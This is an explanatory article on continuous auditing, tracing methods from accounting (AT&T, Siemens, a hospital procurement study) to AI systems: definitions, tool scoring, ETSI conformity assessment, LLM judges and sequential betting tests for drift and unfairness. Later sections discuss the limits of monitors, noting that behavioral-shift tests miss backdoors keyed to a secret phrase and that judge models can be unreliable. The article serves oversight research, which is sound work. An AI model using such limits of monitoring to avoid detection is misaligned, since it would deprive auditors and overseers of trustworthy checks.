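# Continuous auditing of AI systems, adapted from financial auditing

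## How continuous auditing works in accounting

Continuous auditing is the automated, repeated checking of an organisation's records or systems by auditors or on their behalf. It reports departures from set criteria soon after they occur. Accountants developed it from the late 1980s, when large companies already kept their books on computers but auditors still worked on a yearly schedule. In 2022, Matti Minkkinen, Joakim Laine and Matti Mäntymäki of the University of Turku in Finland proposed applying it to AI systems.

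An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, for someone who relies on the result. What is examined, such as a payment process, is called the audit object. The criteria describe how it should be, for example that every payment goes to an approved supplier. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines a finding as a gap between the criteria and the actual condition of the activity in its 2025 guide *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*. Internal auditors work in a unit of the organisation that is separate from the line managers, while external auditors come from an independent outside body, such as the accounting firm that examines a company's annual accounts. Either kind of audit can be periodic, meaning that the auditors examine the system once or at set intervals and describe it as it was at that time.

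### Why a yearly sample stopped being enough

Auditors sampled because people had to read the records. Sampling gives a fair estimate of common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose a company makes 100,000 payments in a year and 20 of them go to a supplier nobody approved. An auditor who draws 100 payments at random will miss all 20 about 98% of the time. Once the payments are in a database, a program can check all 100,000 against the list of approved suppliers, which mostly removes the original reason for sampling.

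Automation also removed some of the people who used to notice problems. Miklos Vasarhelyi (1996), in *The CPAS / CCM experiences*, gave the example of a company that automates its sales invoices. Before, a clerk recalculated the figures and a supervisor signed them off. Afterwards, software does the arithmetic and no supervisor reviews it. The company also loses what Vasarhelyi called the "sniff test", a person's ability to spot something very odd without being told to look for it. Thorough testing before launch does not fully replace this, because data can take too many paths through a large system for anyone to try them all. A system that nobody has touched for years can also go wrong when somebody changes another system that feeds it.

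The IIA notes that auditors who test in cycles may reach a transaction months after it happened. By then, a faulty program may have repeated the same mistake thousands of times.

### Two early designs

In 1989 S. Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy proposed building the auditor's tests into the database application that records transactions. Their embedded audit module compares each transaction with the auditor's criteria as it passes through, and copies failing records to a file for the auditor. This catches problems as early as possible, but it means the auditor's code runs inside the audited company's live system. Vasarhelyi warned that such modules can slow the system down, and advised installing them during major software changes.

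*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) describes a design that stays outside the system it audits. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, developed it for the company's internal auditors. The laboratory's records list a paper on the work, *Continuous Process Audit System*, from October 1989, so the two designs are about the same age.

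The AT&T system required little change to the software it audited. The company's mainframes already produced routine reports for their users, so the developers added an instruction that sent a copy of each chosen report to the auditors. The auditors' own workstation then extracted the figures and stored them in a database. The rest of the process also ran on the auditors' side, in three stages.

A metric is a figure taken directly from a report. For a billing system, Vasarhelyi listed the number of bills to be sent, the number held back because of serious data errors, and the total value of the bills issued. An analytic is a relationship that should hold among metrics. For example, dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed the data checks, plus or minus the change in invoices held over. An alarm goes off when a metric or an analytic differs too much from its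 standard.

Vasarhelyi showed how far simple ratios can carry this, using a fictitious system that bills long-distance calls. Telephone companies send in call records on magnetic tape. On average 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 messages, a message costs $0.71, and 47% of the customers get a 25% discount. The expected billing per tape is then

(130,000 ÷ 2.3) × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400.

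If the tapes bring in half that one day, the auditor can trace back along the chain to find which ratio is off. Each ratio also needs a tolerance. A ratio that normally stays between 1.8 and 2.8 gives a sharper test than one that varies between 1.6 and 3.0. An average can also hide two populations. In Vasarhelyi's example, the ratio is 0.7 for independent telephone companies and 2.7 for the Bell companies, so a single standard of 2.3 would suit neither.

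Drawing on experience at AT&T, Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm for different recipients. The lowest level reports faults in the auditing system itself. The second alerts the managers who run the process to operational problems, the third sends an auditor to investigate, and the fourth warns top management of a serious crisis. The auditing system ran daily tests that auditors would once have run yearly, and an auditor stepped in only when something looked wrong.

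The hard part was finding out what the rules should be. The developers had to piece them together from manuals, system charts, managers and auditors, and Vasarhelyi admitted that they did very little to validate the rules they built into the system. He also expected start-up costs to be higher than for a traditional audit. He saw copied reports as the first phase, with embedded modules like Groomer and Murthy's to follow when the audited systems were due for replacement.

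### Who runs the checks

A company's managers can run the same tests, which is usually called continuous monitoring. The managers responsible for a process check it and use the results to run it better. In continuous auditing, auditors are responsible for the checks and report to people who need a view independent of those managers. Internal auditors report to the board and senior management. External auditors can also do continuous auditing, which an article by KPMG staff in Compact (2013) defines as the collection of audit data and indicators by internal or external auditors.

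Some writers do not distinguish continuous auditing from continuous monitoring by management. *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), a master's thesis at the University of Arizona, treats them as one because auditors and managers can share the output. That is a fair description of the software, but it overlooks the independence from management that makes an audit valuable. A manager whose bonus depends on a process has reasons to set a lenient threshold or explain away an alarm, and the board cannot tell from the manager's dashboard whether this has happened.

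The IIA recommends that auditors do more testing where managers monitor little. Where managers monitor a process thoroughly, auditors can cut back their duplicate tests and examine the monitoring instead: what it flagged, how managers responded, and who can change its settings. Auditors may also build a test and later hand it over to managers, but they should not take responsibility for management's monitoring, since running or repairing what they audit threatens their independence.

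The term "continuous" is used loosely, since few continuous auditing tests need to run in real time. How often a test runs depends on risk and the business's schedule. The IIA's examples include daily tests for duplicate invoices, payroll checks in every pay period and monthly checks of company purchase cards.

### The hospital procurement study

Alexander Kogan, Michael Alles, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Jia Wu tried to measure how well such a system detects errors, using nine months of purchasing records from ten facilities of a hospital group. They published the study, *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*, in *Auditing: A Journal of Practice & Theory* in November 2014.

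Their system checks the records in two layers. The first applies fixed rules to every transaction and reports violations as exceptions, such as a payment to a vendor who is not on the authorised list. This layer uses no statistics because each record either complies with the rules or does not.

Fixed rules cannot catch a problem when every record looks correct on its own. If a hospital usually receives 20 to 30 deliveries a day and records only 10 one day, all 10 records may be in order. The second layer therefore checks daily totals. A statistical model uses past totals to forecast a range for the next day, and a total outside that range is called an anomaly. The cause may be a fault, such as unrecorded deliveries, or something harmless, such as a public holiday. Unlike an exception, which means that a record broke a rule, an anomaly is only a reason for the auditor to investigate.

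The hospital orders goods, receives them and then pays for them, so activity at one stage helps to predict activity at the next. The researchers compared four forecasting models. The simultaneous-equation model estimates the links between stages together. Linear regression predicts one quantity from others in a single equation. The two autoregressive models forecast from recent figures.

After cleaning, 180 days of data were usable. The models trained on the first 100, which left 80 for testing. In each round of the test, the researchers planted errors on eight days and counted how many each model missed. When a model caught an error, they simulated a daily audit by correcting the figure that same day, before the model made its next forecast.

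With same-day correction, the models missed almost none of the errors of 2% and 4%. For errors of 1%, the simultaneous-equation model missed 2.5%, linear regression missed 21%, and both autoregressive models missed more than half. With eight errors a round, the best model therefore missed about one every five rounds, while each autoregressive model missed more than four every round. Below 1%, all the models missed many errors.

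It is unclear what these percentages are measured against, because the paper's definition does not match its worked example. They can hardly be shares of a normal day's total. When 20 to 30 deliveries a day are usual, 2% is about half a delivery, too little for a forecast with a band that wide to detect. Either the base is much larger than a normal day's figure or the planted errors were larger than their labels suggest. The ranking of the models and the finding that they catch large errors and miss small ones still hold, but the study does not show that continuous auditing catches a 2% misstatement.

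Correcting errors quickly helped because each day's records are used to forecast later days. Suppose a clerk's mistake doubles Monday's recorded orders. A model that predicts deliveries from earlier orders will then expect too many deliveries later in the week. A normal day may look suspiciously low, and a day with overstated deliveries may look normal. If the model also re-estimates its equations from the corrupted history, the mistake may increase its estimate of ordinary variation and so widen its band. Correcting Monday's figure on Monday prevents these problems. An auditor who comes once a year cannot do this, so frequent auditing protects later forecasts from past errors as well as giving earlier warning.

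The simulation made the method easier to apply here than it would be in practice. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the correct figure as soon as a model raised a flag. A real auditor would have to contact the warehouse and might wait days for an answer. The genuine records may also have contained old errors that nobody knew about, and a model trained on those records would learn to treat the errors as normal.

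### Alarm floods

An auditor needs to know a detector's false-alarm rate as well as its missed-error rate, since a system that flagged every day would miss nothing but be useless. Even a low false-alarm rate is hard to handle when volumes are large. At a company with 50,000 payments a day, a test that wrongly flags one payment in a thousand produces 50 false alarms a day, and auditors run many such tests.

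Practitioners use the term "alarm flood" when a system produces more alerts than auditors can handle. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, explains in its 2023 article *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management* that oversensitive triggers produce so many alerts that an auditor may overlook the one fraudulent payment among them, while triggers that are too lax never flag it. According to *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, an alarm flood can incapacitate an internal audit department, and the problem is critical to whether companies adopt continuous auditing.

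The German industrial company Siemens piloted continuous auditing in its US internal IT audit department. According to Walker, an audit of one site took almost 70 person-days, and Siemens estimated that it could audit each site only once every two years, too seldom for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on corporate financial controls. Siemens wanted more frequent audits without hiring more people. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2006, reprinted 2018) describes the resulting system, which ran on top of the company's business software and could read from it but not change anything. Like AT&T's earlier system, it was independent of the system it audited.

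Much more of the audit could be automated than expected. Walker puts the first estimate at 25% of audit actions and the later figure at 68%. Alles and colleagues likewise concluded that people grossly underestimate how much of an auditor's procedure and judgement can become formal rules. Automating the audit meant separating the steps in the existing audit programme that a machine could follow from those that still needed a person.

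More automated tests mean more alarms, and Alles and colleagues count preventing floods of alarms among the critical tasks of such a project. They ranked alarms in a hierarchy, so that serious ones would not be mixed in with hundreds of trivial ones, and sent each one to a person chosen by role. A wrong password setting can then go to the administrator who can fix it, leaving the auditor free for matters that need an auditor. Vasarhelyi's four levels at AT&T were based on the same idea. Ranking and routing do not make a bad test more accurate, however. The IIA expects the workload to fall only as companies improve their controls and auditors refine the tests, so it is likely to be heaviest in the first months.

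It is hard to say how many companies got through those months. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018), a reprint of an earlier article, cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some sort of continuous auditing technique and most of the others planned to start soon. The survey is now twenty years old, and "some sort of technique" could mean one script that looks for duplicate invoices. The plans seem to have gone slowly, since in 2025 the IIA still described internal auditors' typical approach as retrospective, with controls tested in cycles.

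## The 2022 definition of continuous AI auditing, and the tools scored against it

Accounting auditors can usually write down the rule they are checking, such as that payments must go to approved suppliers, but often nobody has agreed what a correct output from an AI system would be. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) found general calls to monitor algorithms but no established research on auditing them continuously. They proposed a definition of continuous AI auditing, then scored existing AI audit tools to see how many were suitable for it.

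### The definition, clause by clause

The 2022 paper defines continuous AI auditing as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors". Its job is to check, "continuously and automatically", whether an AI system is consistent with relevant norms and standards. Most of the wording comes from Eulerich and Kalinichenko's 2018 definition of continuous auditing, and the ending comes from a 2021 definition of ethics-based auditing, which checks behaviour against ethical principles or norms.

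"Nearly real-time" rules out periodic audits but sets no maximum delay. The 2018 definition requires only the shortest possible time after the event. That may be seconds for a system that blocks suspicious card payments, but a lender checking whether a credit model predicted defaults correctly has to wait months for borrowers to default.

"Electronic support system" excludes checklists, committees and written procedures, even those used often. Minkkinen and colleagues deliberately limited the concept to the technical component because older definitions stress automation. "For auditors" excludes continuous monitoring by managers. The term "support system" suggests that the system helps an auditor, but here the system itself does the auditing. Minkkinen and colleagues leave the division of work between people and machines to later research.

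"Continuously and automatically" sets two conditions. A test suite that runs by itself once before launch is automatic but not continuous. A manual review that an auditor repeats every week meets neither condition in the sense meant here, because it stops when the auditor stops.

The object of the audit is an AI system. A bank's auditors who test its credit-scoring model are auditing AI, whatever tools they use. An accounting firm that uses machine learning to pick out odd invoices is auditing with AI, which is a separate field. Elsewhere the 2022 paper extends the object to the organisation around the system, and it later lists this as an open question. The scope matters in practice because software can read a model's decisions far more easily than it can find out whether staff ignore complaints about them.

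The last clause names norms and standards but drops the "principles" of the 2021 definition. The paper's reason is that nobody can audit a principle continuously until someone has turned it into a norm or standard. If a lender's principle is to treat applicants fairly, a program can check compliance only after somebody has chosen a measure and a limit, such as a gap of at most five percentage points between approval rates for men and women. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024), from the same Turku group, says that abstract principles need significant translation work before anyone can implement them.

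Dropping the word is sensible, but it moves the ethical argument to when the audit is set up. If the lender picked the wrong comparison at that stage, the audit will keep reporting no problems.

The 2022 definition also drops Eulerich and Kalinichenko's useful requirement that the system identify exceptions and report them to the auditor. A program that logged every breach but alerted nobody could therefore arguably satisfy the 2022 definition.

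### Six criteria and three bands

The 2022 paper draws on a search for work on auditing combined with terms such as "machine learning", "algorithm" and "black box". It includes publications that developed either a tool, which an auditor can apply in practice, or a framework, which is a conceptual model. Each publication could earn one point on each of six criteria. The right-hand column below is a recount from the paper's table of scores.

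| Criterion | What earns the point | Works with the point, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | The system works in real time or nearly so | 15 |
| Repetition | The audit process repeats regularly | 8 |
| Data collection | The process collects and evaluates data | 18 |
| Automation | The audit runs automatically | 20 |
| Predetermined criteria | The tests use criteria set in advance | 25 |
| Legal requirement | The audit serves to meet a legal requirement | 18 |

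Five or six points meant high suitability for continuous AI auditing, three or four meant medium, and two or fewer meant low or uncertain. The paper concluded that few existing frameworks were directly suitable and that many covered only one sector or problem.

The paper's text and table disagree on the numbers. The text gives a total of 35 works, with 7 rated high, 10 medium and 18 low, while the table lists 38, with 8 high, 11 medium and 19 low. The text also reports one tool in the high band but then describes two, Fairlearn and capAI. A facial recognition framework from the World Economic Forum has four points marked in its row but a total of three, and a cloud-storage scheme discussed as medium in the text is missing from the table. The overall picture is the same on either count, with about half the works in the low band.

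### Problems with the scoring

The equal weighting of the six criteria is a bigger problem than the counting. The 2022 paper describes real time, repetition and automation as essential to continuous auditing, and the other three criteria as also belonging to non-continuous audits. Z-Inspection, a process for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, has none of the three essential properties but still reaches the medium band.

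Eight works in the table have all three. Two of them reached only the medium band: CERTIFAI, which tests models with counterfactual explanations, and a control loop that checks automated decisions for bias. The high band includes two works without repetition, a risk management framework from a law journal and a system that tracks information flows in cloud infrastructure.

As that cloud system shows, another gap is that no criterion requires the audit object to be an AI system. The criteria come from definitions of continuous auditing in general. A tool that looks for login flaws in how websites handle cookies scored four points, and a chapter on how auditing has evolved scored five.

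Only three works scored all six points, and none of them is auditing software. Two are guidance from public authorities, the UK Information Commissioner's Office and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission. The third is capAI, a University of Oxford procedure for showing that a system conforms to the EU AI Act. It consists of an internal review protocol, a summary data sheet and an external scorecard. All three works could give an auditor good criteria to automate, but somebody would still have to build the electronic system that the definition requires.

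Fairlearn, which scored five points, is an open-source software library that measures differences in how a model treats groups of people. It runs when a programmer's code calls it. A company could run it every night on the day's decisions and send the results to its auditors, but the company would have to supply the scheduling and alerting that made the process continuous. Fairlearn also contains algorithms that reduce unfairness by changing the model's behaviour, but an internal auditor would have to leave using them to management.

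The software by D'Amour and colleagues also scored five. It simulates fairness problems so that researchers can study how a decision rule might affect a population over time. This is useful for choosing what to monitor, but the software does not examine the decisions of a deployed system.

Similar tools also received different scores. Fairlearn scored five, AI Fairness 360 three and Aequitas one, although all three are open-source toolkits for finding bias in models. Minkkinen and colleagues explain that in low-scoring publications the criteria were "neither mentioned nor specified". This suggests that the scores partly measure how a tool's developers described it. The paper briefly describes each criterion but gives no rule for deciding when a publication has met it.

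The ranking is therefore not much use for choosing a tool. The paper's pessimistic conclusion still holds and is, if anything, too generous, since none of the eight works in the high band is a working system for continuously auditing AI. The bias-checking control loop may come closest to the definition, despite its medium score, but it corrects decisions as well as checking them, which makes it look more like a management control than an audit.

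The authors acknowledge that they may have missed relevant works because they thought it too early for a systematic review. They also did not examine the technical side, including how an auditor gains visibility into an opaque model. This is a large omission because data collection points are of little use if the auditor cannot get the data. The group's 2024 review was systematic, starting from 3,331 search results, but it covered ethics-based auditing in general.

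### Why accounting systems need adapting

Because there are so few AI audit tools to choose from, one could start from the accounting systems, which already run continuously. The 2022 paper describes this as promising but says auditors cannot adopt them directly. Accounting systems are organised around business processes, with records such as purchase orders and invoices, while an AI audit checks whether a system is consistent with norms and standards. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, similarly warns that the analogy with financial audits is useful but "only goes so far".

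An auditor can use one invoice to prove that a company paid an unapproved supplier, but can rarely use one rejected loan application to prove that a credit model discriminates. Proving discrimination requires comparing many decisions and knowing things about the applicants that the lender may not have recorded. The statistical layer of the hospital procurement study, which looked at daily totals, is therefore a better starting point than its fixed rules. But the researchers could compare the records with a correct figure, which an auditor of a hiring model may not have.

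### What others have built since

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) starts with the missing data. It defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant records to answer concrete questions about an AI system. The researchers worked out what this requires in two industrial research projects.

In one project, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits so that staff could search them. The system's operators wanted to track its average confidence for each type of fact over time, while legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded. The system logged its confidence values and users' corrections. The corrections are probably the better evidence, since a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

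The other project involved a platform that pools health data from several small companies. Its operators needed to show that the software had checked patients' consent before it released data for a study. Outside analysts wanted to know which software libraries a study had used. The relevant records came from components that used different programming languages and file formats, so the team had to translate them into a common form before anyone could query them.

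AuditMAI is a blueprint based on this experience, with four steps: choosing the audit questions, setting up data collection, collecting records while the system runs, and analysing them. A prototype called AuditBox implements part of it. The two projects were real, but Waltersdorfer and colleagues left a full evaluation to future work and do not report how many faults the method found or missed.

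They also looked at surveys of audit tools, including one from 2024 by Victor Ojewale and colleagues. Developers often build tools for one purpose, and it is unclear how an auditor should combine them into a workflow. "Tool" can also mean a set of guidelines, an ambiguity that also put capAI near the top of the 2022 table. Many popular fairness tools include a US employment rule that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest rate among the groups. An auditor outside the US who runs such a tool unchanged is testing against the wrong standard.

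A group at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, linked automated assessments to the granting or withdrawal of a certificate. ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps* describes the resulting service. MLOps is the practice of building, releasing and monitoring machine learning models through a largely automated pipeline. The company and an auditor first agree on measurements and limits. Software then extracts the figures from the pipeline and sends them to the auditor, who compares them with the limits. A certification body updates a registry with the result.

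Since the evidence comes from the company's own computers, the company could alter it. The auditor therefore inspects the measuring software and takes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that any later change to the code can be detected. These checks do not prove that the records were accurate when they reached the software.

The group had already piloted the approach on cloud services that banks used to exchange sensitive data with regulators. For machine learning, it had only a technical demonstration in 2023 and planned a pilot on images of energy infrastructure. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* (Knoblauch, 2023) presented the method under that new name, using a vehicle classification system as the example. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a specification with the same name. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems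 in accordance with the EU AI Act*, the institute played a key role in it.

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) contains two worked examples of turning a norm into a metric, both about invented companies. In one, an assistant summarises customer support tickets and must not reveal personal data. The written requirement is that no readable personal data appears in answers or logs, but the metric allows detected personal data in up to 0.5% of them because detection tools raise false alarms. The assistant scores 0.3% and its status is "conformant". In 100,000 answers and log entries, that is 300 possible leaks, and a reader cannot tell from the status alone how many were real.

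The other example concerns drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or performance. A model forecasts a retailer's sales, and a daily test compares recent data with the training data using the population stability index. The usual formula sorts the data into bands and adds up, over all bands,

(p − q) × ln(p ÷ q),

where q is a band's share of the training data and p its share of the recent data. Suppose half the training sales were of cheap products and half of expensive ones, and the recent split is 75% to 25%. The index is then 0.25 × ln 1.5 + (−0.25) × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.27. That happens to be the value in ETSI's example, where the limit is 0.20, so the system fails and its provider plans to retrain the model. The index shows that the inputs have changed, which is a good reason to check the forecasts. It does not show that they have become worse.

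Numbers like these are harder to get when the system writes free text. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, built GOVLLM, an open-source framework that uses other language models as judges. After a chatbot answers, a judge scores the answer on criteria such as privacy, transparency and human oversight. The framework uses the accumulated scores to recommend a chatbot model for each task, and suspends a model whose score falls below a set limit. When several judges disagree strongly, the design calls for a person to decide.

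Dussert tested four small judge models on 49 prepared answers, each with four yes/no questions. The best judge, phi4-mini, agreed with the prepared verdicts 71.9% of the time. The worst, Mistral 7B, agreed 51.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. In a separate test, Mistral's stated reasons still supported its own scores 92.7% of the time, so an auditor who checked only whether the reasons matched the scores would have found little wrong.

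The judges were also sensitive to things that should not matter. When Dussert changed the order of the four questions, phi4-mini's agreement on privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5%. The question order is the most likely cause, because the judge was given the same ten answers both times. Still, there were only ten privacy cases, and Dussert puts the margin of error for a single criterion at close to 30 points. Using the best-performing judge for each criterion raised agreement to 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for phi4-mini alone across three question orders. Dussert picked those judges using the same cases that produced the 72.6%, which biases the result upward.

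All of this ran on one laptop, with models of at most seven billion parameters, and larger models may judge better. GOVLLM can also monitor a deployed chatbot for drift, but Dussert did not test this on production data. The scores go first to the organisation that operates the chatbot, so GOVLLM is a tool for continuous monitoring rather than continuous auditing unless auditors control the settings and receive the results.

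## When continuous checks find what a periodic audit misses

The case for auditing AI systems continuously rests on four claims: the systems change after an audit, some of the changes affect whether a system still meets the audit's criteria, automated checks can detect those changes, and they detect them early enough for somebody to act. Where any of these is false, an audit every year or after every update may work just as well.

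### How AI systems change after an audit

Some models keep learning while people use them. If a shop retrains its recommendation model every night on the day's clicks, the model the auditors examined is no longer in use the next morning.

Other models stay fixed until their owner replaces or reconfigures them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists common ways owners alter a language model after release: fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples), storing its parameters less precisely to cut computing costs, training a smaller model to imitate it, and rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, warns that a model customers pay to access can change without notice.

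*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) documents such a change at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes that doctors then edit. The researchers compared notes from the 60 days before and after a model update in the rheumatology department. The new drafts were more concise and had a different structure, so doctors spent less effort reorganising them and cutting irrelevant material. An audit completed the week before the update would have described only the old drafts. The hospital knew about this update, but Zhou and colleagues report that updates are often unannounced.

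A model can also go wrong without anyone changing it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions changes in what people ask, who the users are and which documents a system looks up. A credit model trained in good years may have to score very different applicants in a recession. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that people also adapt to a system's outputs.

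Continuous checks add most when the owner updates the model without announcing it, when the model learns continuously, or when the model stays the same but the conditions around it change. If the owner reliably announces each new version, an audit triggered by the release covers it. For a fixed model with a stable user base, last year's audit may still be accurate.

### Changes that matter to the criteria

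The scribe update was an improvement, as many rheumatologists said. A detected change is therefore only a reason to investigate, as were the anomalies in the hospital procurement study.

Updating a model for one purpose can make its behavior worse in unrelated areas. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to safety, and its answers became more toxic on average. The most toxic version was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The stereotype examples are an obvious possible cause, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the other tasks. Whatever the cause, a company that updates its model cannot assume that last year's audit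 findings still hold, even in areas the update was not meant to change.

### Why a daily test needs its own statistics

A conventional test at the 5% level wrongly reports a problem in one out of 20 systems that have none. That error rate is tolerable in a yearly audit, but an auditor who runs the test every day on fresh data should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) from a system that never changes. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first two weeks is 51%.

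Real monitoring tools often test even more frequently, on overlapping data. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a 5% test on a rolling window, rerun with each new observation, which Li calls the industry default. The test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanging streams in one dataset and 67% in another. When there was a real change, 16 of 60 detections in the first dataset came before the change.

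One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried halving the permitted error with every new batch of data. This keeps false alarms down, but by the tenth halving the test requires 99.995% confidence, and it became slow to detect real unfairness.

### The lending example

Chugg and colleagues proposed a test that an auditor can check after every observation. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and keeps betting that the model treats two groups differently. The money is the evidence. Each observation multiplies it by

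1 + λd,

where d records the outcome and λ is the share of the money at stake. The auditor raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 20.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B. The auditor repeatedly draws one applicant from each group at random and sets λ at 0.2.

| Model approves | d | Chance | Evidence is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| only A's applicant | +1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 1.2 |
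| only B's applicant | −1 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 0.8 |
| both or neither | 0 | 50% | 1 |

Because the evidence grows by multiplication, the typical growth per pair is an average of logarithms:

0.3 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.01007.

The alarm threshold is ln 20 ≈ 2.996, which takes about 2.996 ÷ 0.01007 ≈ 298 pairs to reach. The number varies widely by chance from one audit to another. Roughly one in ten audits would reach 20 within 100 pairs, and about one in ten would still be below 20 after 600.

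If the model approves both groups at the same rate, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit after any number of bets. If more than 5% of such gamblers eventually reached 20 units and stopped there, the average wealth across all gamblers would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole life of the test, however often the auditor looks.

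A stake of 0.2 is the best choice for this gap, but a real auditor would not know the gap. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake, λ, as the data come in. The 5% limit still holds as long as each bet is based only on past observations.

Smaller gaps take much longer to find. If the approval rates are 55% and 50%, even the best stake needs about 1,200 pairs, four times as many as for a gap twice as large. A yearly audit that sampled 300 pairs would probably miss a gap that small. Continuous checks accumulate evidence month after month, so they can find a fault the audit missed even if nothing has changed since.

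Accumulating evidence delays the alarm when the fault appears late. Suppose the model approves half of each group for the first 1,000 pairs, and then A's rate rises to 60%. While the rates are equal, the gambler slowly loses money, because a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 1,000 pairs, the evidence has typically shrunk to about 1/27,000. The gambler has to recover that loss first, so the alarm comes about 1,310 pairs after the gap opens.

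Chugg and colleagues reduce this loss with an adaptive stake, which stays near zero while the data show no gap. Their bound on the time to an alarm doesn't specify constant factors, so a long period without a gap can still lengthen the delay.

Other designs restart the betting. One opens a new one-unit bet at every observation and tracks whichever bet has grown the most, so a bet opened just as the gap appears carries none of the earlier losses. But if new bets keep opening forever, one will eventually grow large enough by chance to trigger a false alarm. The auditor therefore has to give up the 5% limit on the lifetime chance of a false alarm and control the average time until one occurs instead.

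In the designs that Zhou and colleagues describe, the alarm threshold is also the guaranteed average number of observations before a false alarm. A threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20. A lender that wants an average of at least 10,000 pairs has to set the threshold at 10,000. With λ at 0.2, the alarm would then typically come within about 915 pairs of the gap opening, however long the model had run without a gap. That is faster than 1,310 but much slower than the 298 from the simple example.

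### Tests for language models

A chatbot's answers have no approval rate, so the auditor first has to turn them into numbers. Richter and colleagues send each prompt to both the version that passed the audit and the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts how the two sets of scores differ, and its output sets the bet on the next scores.

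Researchers tried the test on three small open models after removing the models' safety training. With up to 2,000 answers, it caught even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it raised false alarms on fewer than 5% of unchanged models. An outside auditor could run the test through an ordinary paid connection, without seeing inside the model. The test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase. It also depends on the program that scores the answers, and nobody has a reliable one for behaviour such as deception.

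Choosing the score in advance is also hard because nobody knows what will change. Zhou and colleagues had a language model read the incoming text and propose yes/no questions to bet on. In one experiment, they raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. Their system soon learned to bet on whether a review mentioned ambience. A fixed monitor set to track ambience from the start was slower to detect the change because the sample text they had written for it worked poorly. The adaptive monitors were also substantially faster than the fixed ones on the hospital notes. The researchers built those streams from notes written before and after a known update, so the result does not show how the monitors would perform over months of live use.

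All these methods need a period of normal behaviour for comparison. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models' performance fell as conversation history built up, starting at the first turn, so there was no such period. In one replay, detectors set to a 5% false-alarm rate caught at most 6.7% of the changes, hardly better than chance. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing answers with an outside standard, such as a set of questions with known answers.

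The scoring model can also change, so an auditor may see scores fall when the chatbot is as good as before. Li's solution is to keep 200 answers that people have already marked and have the scoring model mark one of them after every five live items. These answers never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the scoring model. When Li replaced one Gemini scoring model with another, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. This automated check still relies on human judgement, because people had to mark the 200 answers.

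### What an approval gap leaves out

Auditors can't check a loan decision against a matching document, the way they check an invoice against a purchase order. In the lending example, the alarm shows that approval rates differ, but whether that difference breaches a norm depends on how someone translated the norm into a number.

Approval rates of 50% for one group and 60% for another pass the American four-fifths rule, since 50 ÷ 60 is 83%, which is above the 80% threshold. Another norm, equal opportunity, applies only to people who deserve approval, which for a lender means applicants who would repay. It requires the model to approve the same share of these applicants in each group.

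*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) shows how much two fairness measures can differ for the same model. The researchers trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between men and women. On one dataset, an ordinary model had a gap of 17 points in its overall rate of positive predictions and 7.5 points in the rate among people who really earned that much. A similar model, trained to equalise the overall rates, reduced the first gap to 0.4 points, but its second gap was 32 points. A continuous audit of only the overall rates would have approved this model every day, because the 0.4-point gap was within the limit.

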